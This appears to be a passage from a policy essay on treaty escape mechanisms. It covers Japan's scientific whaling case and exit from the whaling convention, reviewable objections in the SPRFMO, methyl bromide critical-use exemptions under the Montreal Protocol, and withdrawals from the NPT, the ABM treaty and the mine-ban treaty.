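JARPA II roughly doubled the target for minke whales and added two larger species. Japan said it now wanted to study the whole Antarctic ecosystem and competition between whale species. The court found that JARPA and JARPA II had much in common. Japan had also started JARPA II more than a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, and 63 committee participants refused to assess the new plan for that reason. The court thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

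The method for choosing the sample size also allowed researchers to work backwards from a desired catch. Japan calculated how many whales it would need to detect a fall in the share of mature females that are pregnant, starting from 90 per cent. Detecting a rate of decline of 1.5 per cent within six years would take 663 whales a year, but only 87 a year if the study lasted twelve years. Detecting a rate of decline of 1 per cent within six years would take 1,617 a year. All of these calculations are legitimate, so the sample size depends on which one the researchers choose. Japan's choices consistently led to about 850 minke whales, and the research plan gave very little explanation for most of those choices.

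For fin and humpback whales, Japan chose the twelve-year period and a sample of 50 a year, although according to its own plan one of the main measurements required at least 131. The programme was therefore likely to kill fin and humpback whales without producing the intended findings, yet Japan used the comparison between the species to justify the large catch of minke whales.

Japan then missed its targets by a wide margin. It killed 853 minke whales in the first season but averaged only about 450 a year and took 103 in 2012–13. It took no humpbacks, after a request from the Commission's chair, and few fin whales, partly because its main ship could not haul large ones on board. Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a fire and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges thought sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the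 two seasons before the incidents Japan cited.

The missed targets damaged Japan's case most when it tried to explain them away. Japan told the court that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if it ran the study longer or accepted less precision, which implied that it had not needed a target of 850. It had also never revised the targets or the aims to reflect its actual catch.

The scientific results were also limited. After the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from a total of nine whales and did not concern the programme's aims.

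Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists satellite tagging, small tissue samples, photographic identification and acoustic tracking among the methods that Australia and others had developed. The court expected Japan to analyse whether such methods could reduce the catch, though it did not require Japan to use them wherever possible. It found no evidence of any such analysis. A 2007 paper that Japan submitted in its defence called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

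The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling, because it read the moratorium as forbidding all whaling except valid research and traditional subsistence hunting by indigenous people.

### From the judgment to Japan's exit

Japan revoked the permits and sent no whalers to the Antarctic for the 2014–15 season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It then started the new programme, NEWREP-A. The target of 333 minke whales was about 60 per cent lower than the old one but more than three times what the fleet had killed in 2012–13. An expert panel convened by the Scientific Committee found that Japan had not shown why it needed to kill whales for this research. The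 panel could only advise, and Australia could no longer bring the same kind of case without Japan's consent.

The judgment made Japan design a smaller programme, but it did not stop the hunting. Japan had killed whales under research permits for more than two decades before another government brought a case.

In September 2018 Japan asked the Commission to allow commercial whaling of abundant stocks again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day in its coastal waters and exclusive economic zone. At the same time it ended its Antarctic hunt.

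All three countries still permit commercial whaling. Norwegian whalers killed 415 of the 1,157 minke whales their quota allowed in 2024. Japan's fleet killed 294 whales in 2023, mostly Bryde's whales, and added fin whales to its hunt in 2024. The only company that hunts fin whales in Iceland killed 24 in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025.

### Would the whaling states have left sooner?

Defenders of these opt-outs argue that the clauses kept whaling nations inside the convention, where other members could at least see their data and put pressure on them. The 1946 treaty could not enter into force without ratification by several whaling powers, including Norway and the Soviet Union, and those governments had little reason to let a majority close down their industry. Iceland's departure supports the argument, because Iceland left the convention when it had no objection to rely on.

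Norway is the strongest example in favour of allowing objections. It objects openly, hunts an abundant species, and has stayed a member for more than forty years. Without the objection, it would probably have had to end its hunt or leave the convention, and it seems unlikely to have ended the hunt for good.

The evidence from Japan is more mixed. In the country's last commercial season in the Antarctic, 1986–87, its fleet took 1,941 minke whales. The first research programme set a target of 300, a reduction of about 85 per cent. If Japan had left the convention in 1987 and continued at the old level, many more whales would have died. But American sanctions had made Japan give up its objection, and leaving the convention would not have protected its fishing fleet from those sanctions.

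Research permits allowed Japan to kill more whales in its last years as a member of the convention than it killed after leaving. In those years it aimed to take 333 whales a year in the Antarctic and about 300 in the North Pacific. Its total catch in 2023 was less than half the combined target. Falling demand for whale meat and the cost of a distant fleet explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that, by leaving, Japan lost the legal basis the convention had given it for hunting in the Antarctic. Leaving did not lead to more whaling by Iceland either, as it caught no whales between its departure and its return.

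These catches suggest that the threat to leave was real but that members overestimated how much harm it would do, at least by the 2000s. They do not show that allowing an opt-out was a mistake. The Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban on all commercial whaling in 1982, so a government that objected in order to keep hunting an abundant stock had a serious argument. But the procedure gave that government no reason to make the argument and assigned nobody to judge it.

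### Objections that a panel can review

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose founding convention took effect in 2012, kept the right to object but attached conditions to it. A member has 60 days to object to a decision and must explain its grounds in detail. The only permitted grounds are that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the member, or that it conflicts with the organisation's convention or the international law of the sea.

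The objector must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" to the rule it rejects and starts on the same date. A panel of three then reviews the objection. The objecting state chooses one member, the chair of the organisation's commission chooses another, and the two sides agree on the third. Unlike in the whaling convention, the decision can still become binding on the objecting state after the review.

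Russia was the first to test the procedure. Catches of Chilean jack mackerel, a fish that migrates between coastal waters and the high seas, had peaked at five million tonnes in 1995 and collapsed. In 2013 the commission limited the catch to 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to what each member had caught in 2010. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from one ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peru's records showed that Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to it. The commission disregarded the Russian figure, which left Russia with no quota. Russia objected and gave itself a quota of 19,944 tonnes.

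The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) did not settle where all of the *Lafayette*'s fish had come from. It found that a quota of zero unjustifiably discriminated against Russia, which had a long history in the fishery, and gave the other members a possible windfall. It also found that Russia's own quota was not equivalent to the commission's measure, because Russian ships could have taken fish that other members were counting on, even though Russia had promised to stop once the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes.

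New Zealand had argued that no Russian quota could ever be equivalent, because it would have to come out of the total or out of someone else's share. The panel rejected this argument because it would have made the right to object useless in disputes over quotas. It recommended that Russia fish only once the data showed that the others were unlikely to use up the total, and stop when the total was reached. SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013) reports that Russia agreed to follow the recommendations. The panel had issued its findings eleven weeks after the objection.

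Ecuador did less well in 2018. It had received a quota of 1,377 tonnes and wanted 6,500, which it called the minimum needed to operate a single vessel. It argued that the commission had divided the catch only by past fishing, which shuts out developing countries that have never had a fleet. The SPRFMO Review Panel agreed in its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) that using past catches alone could be unlawful. But Ecuador had received a quota in 2015 without having caught any of the fish on the high seas, so the commission must have considered something else. The panel also found no discrimination, but warned that failing to increase Ecuador's share over a longer period might amount to it.

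Ecuador's alternative measure failed too. Ecuador proposed to take the extra fish from 58,418 tonnes that it called an unused reserve. The panel explained that the commission had set this amount aside for catches in the national waters of Peru and Ecuador. Using it on the high seas risked raising the total catch of a stock that was still recovering. The panel suggested other ways to help Ecuador, such as giving members with very small quotas the first chance at quota that others want to transfer.

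Governments still use the procedure. Russia objected again in 2023, and a panel issued its findings five days after the hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

Under similar terms in the whaling convention, Norway could have argued in 1982 that the moratorium lacked the scientific basis the convention requires. It would also have had to propose a catch limit that protected whales as well as the moratorium did, and defend that limit before a panel. The hardest question for the panel would have been whether any catch could be equivalent to zero, the same question New Zealand raised about Russia's quota.

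## Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also sets limits of zero, but members cannot escape them by objecting, the way Norway escaped the whaling moratorium. A government that still needed the pesticide methyl bromide after the deadline had to ask the other parties for permission, which covered one year's supply at a time. Requests fell from about 18,700 tonnes for 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, to none in 2026.

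Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, fungi, weeds and soil worms. Growers of strawberries, tomatoes, peppers and melons injected it into the ground under plastic sheets before planting, and other users fumigated flour mills, stored food and timber with it. The gas is very poisonous to people, and some of it escapes into the air and destroys ozone. Growers wanted to keep using it because one treatment dealt with many pests, while substitutes often worked against only some of them, cost more or still lacked approval from national regulators.

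### A vote that binds everyone

The parties brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992 through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, most countries that use the gas have ratified it. Once the treaty covers a substance, the parties can tighten the limits on it through an adjustment, which needs no ratification.

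The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* requires the parties to try first to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt it, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive official notice of it. A party needs an exemption only if it wants a looser rule. It may always adopt stricter measures, so a country in Denmark's position would need no permission.

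The Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997) moved the end date for methyl bromide in developed countries from 2010 to 2005. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2H*, those countries had to cut their consumption to 75 per cent of its 1991 level in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 30 per cent in 2003 and zero in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so using up old stocks does not count.

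The limit of zero does not cover production or imports for uses the parties agree are "critical". Without this exemption, a government whose growers had no substitute would have had to break the treaty or leave it, and would have had good reason to resist an early deadline.

### What a government had to show

At the same meeting in 1997 the parties agreed on the conditions for an exemption. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use qualifies only if:

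- a lack of methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption";
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances;
- they have taken all feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions;
- existing stocks cannot supply enough of the gas;
- the government can demonstrate an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. Developed countries must have research programmes in place.

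The government makes the initial judgment on market disruption and alternatives. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's body of technical experts, then reviews every condition except market disruption, so only the other parties are left to question a government's claim about its markets.

Applications followed a yearly cycle. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the agency invited growers and other users in the United States to apply, and the government combined their needs into a nomination. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows how the review worked near the end. Governments submitted nominations in January, and a specialist committee met in March. The committee could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say it was unable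 to assess the request and ask for more information. It started from the amount most recently approved, so a government could not easily ask for more than the year before. All the parties then decided at their annual meeting.

In 2004 the parties also required any government that wanted exemptions after 2005 to submit a strategy for ending them, explain how it had judged economic feasibility and account for its stocks. Their decision described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations from the phase-out".

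In emergencies, *Decision IX/7* lets a party use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after simply notifying the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat and TEAP later assess the use against the same criteria. As with the EU's safeguard clauses, the government can act before the assessment, but the cap limits the damage if its claim proves weak.

### The quarrel over American requests

The parties could not agree on the first requests at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. The main difficulty was the size of the American request. The United States eventually asked for 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than all other developed countries together, and received 9,553. Of this, 611 tonnes came from a supplementary request, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) put that amount into effect.

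The United States consumed about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, so the timetable allowed it roughly 7,650 tonnes in 2004. In 2005, when the limit fell to zero, it produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses, which meant the phase-out made almost no difference to its new supply that year.

According to TEAP, American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the exemption for 2005. The conditions allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need. In the government's defence, private firms owned the stocks and might not sell them to the growers who needed them. TEAP accepts that trade in any product requires some reserve, but a reserve larger than a year's approved use is hard to justify on that ground.

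The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued EPA for allowing new production despite these stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the case, ruling that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The other governments still had some leverage, since the United States needed their approval every year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, which covered 2006 and 2007, permitted less new production than the total exemption and required governments to make up the difference from stocks.

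The first exemptions were also larger than users needed. Developed countries reported using about 11,500 of the 16,050 tonnes the parties had approved for 2005. The United States used 7,170 tonnes, three quarters of its allowance, and the EU used 2,530 of its 4,393.

The table gives the American figures in tonnes.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% |
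| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 86% |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 83% |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 98% |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 84% |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 100% |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 100% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Strawberry growers used nearly all of the last American exemption. The decline in approved amounts probably overstates how quickly users gave up methyl bromide, because some of them could draw on old stocks. TEAP warns that a smaller exemption is not direct evidence that growers have switched to an alternative.

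Other developed countries followed the same course. The EU received its last exemption for 2008 and Japan for 2013. Developing countries could apply from 2015, and the parties cut their first requests more deeply, from 505 tonnes to 333. By 2023, South Africa was the only developing country that still had an exemption, for 19 tonnes.

The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The provincial government did not allow the main substitute fumigants because of concerns about groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive on a large scale. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed the nursery 2.85 tonnes in 2025, and the parties noted Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl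 bromide on soil before planting.

### The exemption without a cap

Canada still allows methyl bromide for some quarantine treatments, which the treaty has never limited. Quarantine treatment keeps foreign pests from spreading in goods such as logs and fruit. Pre-shipment treatment is fumigation shortly before export to meet official requirements on pests, which may or may not be foreign. Article 2H excludes the amounts used for both purposes from the calculation of a country's production and consumption. This scope exclusion has no end date, and governments need no approval to use it. A 1999 amendment added a duty to report the amounts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

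TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts production for these purposes at 8,935 tonnes in 2024, up from 8,026 in 2023, and consumption at about 8,000 tonnes. The United States and India account for almost half of consumption. Reported consumption has fallen by about a fifth over the past few years, while critical uses have disappeared.

The exclusion also lets each government classify its own uses. The United States is the only party that counts the treatment of soil for nursery plants as quarantine. Elsewhere this was a controlled use, and governments had to phase it out through the critical-use procedure. According to a 2009 estimate, American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under the quarantine label, about 500 times Canada's final exemption. TEAP believes the amount has fallen since then but has no accurate figures.

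Atmospheric concentrations of methyl bromide fell as countries phased out controlled uses, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. TEAP attributes 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year to quarantine, pre-shipment and unknown sources. Some of the gas may come from uses that governments never reported. The yearly review could not detect such uses because the committee saw only the requests that governments chose to submit.

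### Did the procedure cause the decline?

Better alternatives might have ended most critical uses even without a yearly review. Until 2017 the parties never cut an American request by more than a fifth, yet the requests fell by 98 per cent between 2005 and 2016, evidently because many growers had found alternatives. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, turf, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios among the sectors that no longer needed an exemption.

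Review reduced exemptions much less where users lacked alternatives to methyl bromide. Australia's exemption for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers, stayed at about 29 or 30 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2023. Canada's total was 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. These amounts should have fallen sooner if expiry alone could force users to change.

However, the exemption procedure probably helped bring alternatives into use. Governments had to show that they were supporting research and seeking approval for substitutes, and a grower whose supply might end next year had a strong reason to test one. The reviewers also had more influence than their small cuts suggest, because a government that expected a refusal could ask for less initially.

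Pre-shipment fumigation suggests that alternatives are not enough to end the use of methyl bromide. The Ozone Secretariat reports that TEAP told the parties in November 2025 that substitutes were available for most pre-shipment uses. Heat, cold and other gases such as phosphine can replace methyl bromide in many cases, but exporters can keep using it without explaining why they have not switched.

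The comparison is somewhat unfair to exporters. A strawberry grower can change fumigants once a national regulator approves the new one, but an exporter also needs the importing country to accept it. India, for example, requires methyl bromide treatment for logs from Uruguay. Quarantine treatments must also kill practically every pest, since a few survivors can start an infestation. Some quarantine use would therefore probably have been approved under a yearly review. Fumigating nursery soil in the United States is more like the critical uses, because other countries phased out the same treatment when they had to justify it.

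New Zealand cut its quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, although the treaty does not limit this use. It lowered the permitted concentration of the gas in workplace air, and companies had to capture the gas after fumigation, which doubled the cost of using it. Stripping the bark from logs then became competitive. Part of the reduction only moved the use abroad, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

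The decline in critical uses therefore depended on alternatives, but yearly expiry made those alternatives harder for users to ignore. A critical-use exemption ended unless a government applied and the parties approved it again, whereas the quarantine and pre-shipment exclusion continues unless the parties agree to change it. In 2026 TEAP suggested that the parties consider limiting the exclusion to quarantine, which would require agreement from governments whose exporters still rely on pre-shipment fumigation.

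## Leaving arms treaties when "supreme interests" are at stake

Arms treaties rarely allow limited exceptions like the Montreal Protocol's, which let governments ask for a limited amount of a banned pesticide for one more year. A government that decides it needs a forbidden weapon usually has to leave the treaty, and many treaties let it do so by declaring that its "supreme interests" are in danger. The best-known such clause is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which drafters of proposed AI treaties have copied. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, all members except five nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology.

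### What Article X requires

The wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A party could leave that treaty if it decided that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests (Hansard, 1963). It had to give the other parties three months' notice. The NPT's negotiators added requirements that a departing state also notify the United Nations Security Council and describe the extraordinary events in its notice (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004).

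Members of the NPT cannot block another member's withdrawal. But Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the required notice was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace. The real check on a withdrawing state therefore lies outside the treaty, with the Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

Lawyers disagree about how free states are to leave the NPT. Joyner (2012), asking whether Iran could leave, places it among the treaties whose parties agreed in advance that each could end its obligations unilaterally. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right qualified, because a state may use it only after deciding that events of the specified kind have occurred. The two views are closer than they seem. A government that left because it wanted the prestige of a bomb would be breaking the treaty, but the words "it decides"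 let that government judge its own reasons first, and the NPT has no tribunal to review its judgment, whereas a WTO panel could examine whether Russia faced an emergency.

### Why exit instead of exceptions

Trade agreements can still work when members make small departures from them. When Sweden limited shoe imports, the rest of its trade continued, and other governments could estimate their losses and ask for compensation. But even a few nuclear weapons held under an exception to the NPT would defeat the treaty's purpose, and compensation would not protect neighbouring countries from them.

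An emergency exception would also give states a reason to keep weapons factories and materials ready before any crisis, and their rivals would have to prepare for that. Withdrawal with notice warns rivals and gives them the same freedom if they choose to leave too. The departing state loses the benefits of membership, which should discourage it from leaving over a minor problem.

The drawback is that a government that needs only a limited exception has to leave the whole treaty. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets members keep some mines for purposes such as training people to clear them, but not for defending a border. A government that wants to mine one stretch of frontier must therefore also abandon its promises not to produce or export mines.

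### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude an inspection agreement until 1992. Inspectors then found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. According to IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, fuel North Korea had removed from a reactor in the late 1980s may have contained enough plutonium for one or two bombs, although nobody outside the country knew whether it had built any.

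The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited American military exercises with South Korea, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the conduct of the IAEA, which it accused of serving the United States. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

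North Korea's notice of withdrawal had worked well as a bargaining tool. In a 1994 agreement, the United States promised fuel oil and help with two modern power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It reasoned that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

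Article X does not rule out this argument, since it does not mention suspended notices. But the general law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and staying in the treaty for another decade looks much more like revoking a notice than suspending it. North Korea's interpretation would also defeat the purpose of notice, because any government could use up 89 days of the notice period, suspend it, and leave with one day's warning whenever it was convenient. The Security Council had one day to respond to reasons that were partly new.

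North Korea defended its exit by pointing to American threats. The Acronym Institute quotes a commentary from North Korea's ruling party on the need to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq", which the United States had just invaded. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quotes the government's assurance that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

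If the January 2003 announcement counted as a fresh notice, the notice period ended on 10 April. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reports that the general view at the time was that North Korea was out from that date, though neither the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records) nor the other members had issued a statement. VOA reported that Japan still considered North Korea bound because it had not followed the procedure. The United States and others sought a statement from the Security Council, but China and Russia blocked it. Members have since avoided the question at their conferences, and the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate.

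Whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid matters for inspections. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the country's inspection agreement lasts only as long as it is a party to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, inspectors lost their legal right to return just when other governments most needed to know what was happening.

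The Security Council did not impose binding sanctions on North Korea or demand that it retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty until after the country tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. More sanctions followed a second test in 2009, but North Korea did not return to the treaty. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that the country has carried out six tests and probably has dozens of warheads, and that in May 2026 its UN envoy again denied that the treaty bound it.

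North Korea had good reason to feel threatened in early 2003, after the American president had grouped it with Iraq in an "axis of evil", so its security argument was not simply a pretext. But it had obstructed inspections long before that, and its assurance about peaceful purposes proved worthless within four years. Testing only whether its fear was sincere would not have settled the case, because a state can be truly afraid and still lie about what it has been doing.

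### What a leaving state should give back

Several governments and experts have therefore looked at what a state keeps when it leaves. A member can import reactors, fuel and training on the promise of peaceful use, learn what it needs and then give three months' notice. The most detailed proposals come from Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections department when North Korea left. Ford notes that Goldschmidt took into account the explicit right to leave in Article X. He left that right in place but wanted the Security Council to decide in advance that a state found in breach could not escape inspection by leaving, and would have to give up nuclear equipment and material obtained as a member.

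The Council took a smaller step in 2009 with resolution 1887, which affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. The resolution also encouraged exporters to reserve in their contracts the right to demand the return of equipment they supply and any weapons-usable material made with it. A working paper for the treaty's 2015 review conference, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry (2015), urged members to agree on recommendations about withdrawal. The conference ended without agreement on a final document, and Ford writes that the issue has "languished".

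Many non-aligned governments object that such conditions would rewrite Article X without the amendment procedure. A right of return would also have given suppliers little to reclaim from North Korea, which built its main plutonium reactor itself from a published British design, and suppliers cannot take back what engineers have learned. The right would matter more for a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel. Continued inspections would be useful in either case because they do not depend on where the equipment came from.

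Iran may test these ideas. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* describes a bill that cites Article X and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, including those of June 2025. Attacks on nuclear facilities clearly relate to the treaty's subject matter, so Iran would meet the wording more easily than most states. A supporter of the bill said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), published in November, a senior lawmaker was still calling for withdrawal. As in 1993, the government may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

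### When a leading power leaves

In December 2001, the United States used the supreme-interests clause of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to give Russia the required six months' notice that it was leaving. The treaty had limited both countries' defences against long-range missiles, because a country that felt safe behind its defences might be more willing to strike first. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile states.

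The United States followed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's withdrawal procedure, but it justified leaving by a threat it predicted. Apart from Russia and China, no potential enemy had a missile proven to reach the American mainland. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, it declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States faced no sanctions and could have vetoed any proposed in the Security Council. The main risk for a leading power that leaves a treaty is how its rivals may respond.

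### Five exits from the mine-ban treaty

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also acted on a predicted threat when they gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine-ban treaty. Article 20 of that treaty lets a state leave without a threat to its supreme interests, but the state must explain its reasons in full and wait six months.

All five governments cited Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, conceded that his country faced no immediate military threat. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам. Инфографика* quotes, in Russian, a statement in which he cited Finland's long border with Russia and the way Russia was fighting, and promised not to use mines in peacetime. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of Lithuania's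 parliament as saying that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions".

Other members regretted the withdrawals but did not treat the reasons as invented. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), adopted that December, describes the withdrawals as an exercise of national sovereignty. Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje* reports that Croatia's interior minister said a year later that his country understood the security concerns. But he disputed the military benefit of mines. Minefields had not decided Croatia's own war in 1995, and mines had killed or injured more than 600 people there since 1996.

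Nobody was responsible for deciding between these views, and states citing the same threat have very different plans. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that the country had no plans to use mines. Finland intends to start making one million in 2028. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland wants almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have talked of exporting mines to allies. Under a necessity test, reviewers might have accepted that some mines were needed and still questioned 15 million. Because exit is the only option, a state with a good reason to leave is freed from the ban entirely.

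Some duties survive withdrawal because all five states had also joined an older protocol on mines, which requires armies to record minefields and, for many types of mine, to fence and mark them. The broader ban probably no longer binds them, even under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of treaties. A legal commentary reposted by Practice Source as *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* casts doubt on whether states such as Finland or Lithuania have a continuing customary duty.

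### Ukraine's attempt to pause the ban

Ukraine's position was very different because it was already at war. Under Article 20, if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period expires, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The treaty also allows no reservations. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention* reports that 299 members of parliament voted for the suspension to last until Russia's aggression ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry, which argued that Russia's use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

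In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the law professor Robert Kolb examines the legal case for suspension. Even if the right to leave a treaty includes the milder step of pausing it, a pause has to meet the same conditions as leaving, including the wartime delay. Russia's conduct also cannot count as a breach that releases Ukraine, because Russia is not a party to the convention.

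The remaining argument is that circumstances have changed fundamentally since Ukraine joined. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that the rule on such changes does not apply to armed conflict. Kolb is less certain, because Ukraine may have joined on the assumption that it would never have to fight a country free to use mines. But Ukraine promised never to use them "under any circumstances", and he notes that no international tribunal has accepted such an argument since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codified the rule, came into force. Even with a good claim, Ukraine would first have to go through a procedure with the other members.

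Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty. In December 2025 the members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and invited Ukraine to keep talking, but they imposed no penalty. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including types that drones can drop, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

| State | Treaty | Notice | Took effect |
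|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 March 1993, renewed 10 January 2003 | Disputed; most often dated to 10 April 2003 |
| United States | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine-ban treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine-ban treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine-ban treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
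| Ukraine | Mine-ban treaty | 18 July 2025 (suspension) | Not valid, according to the members |

### Does a clause that works only in calm times protect anyone?

To Ukraine, the wartime rule looks perverse, because Finland could leave while at peace but the country Russia had invaded could not. The rule also gives threatened states a reason to leave early, since they cannot leave once war breaks out. Russia's neighbours therefore had to decide while the danger was still hypothetical. If the treaty had let members suspend the ban after an invasion, some of them might have stayed until they needed mines. However, they would still have had none on the first day of a war, because the treaty also bans production and stockpiling.

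Defenders of the rule answer that it exists to protect civilians, who need it most in wartime. Rune Dale-Andresen, international director of Norwegian People's Aid, says in the organisation's *States Parties Affirm* that accepting a suspension would have opened "a back door" just when the obligations are supposed to apply. Armies seldom lay mines in peacetime, so a ban on using them that ended when war broke out would restrain almost nobody.

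This argument is convincing for mines, which go on killing farmers and children for decades after the fighting. The rule has not stopped Ukraine from using them, but it keeps that use unlawful, so other members can press Ukraine to stop and no later government can cite an accepted precedent. That protection is real but limited, and it depends on members being willing to criticise a country whose cause most of them support.

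The NPT does not delay withdrawal during wartime, and the concern is that a state can leave in the middle of a crisis. The three-month notice period gives the Security Council little time to agree on a response. The Council had three months in 1993 and another three counting from January 2003, and it imposed no sanctions in either period. A longer notice period would help only if governments intended to act during it.

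### Would states join without a way out?

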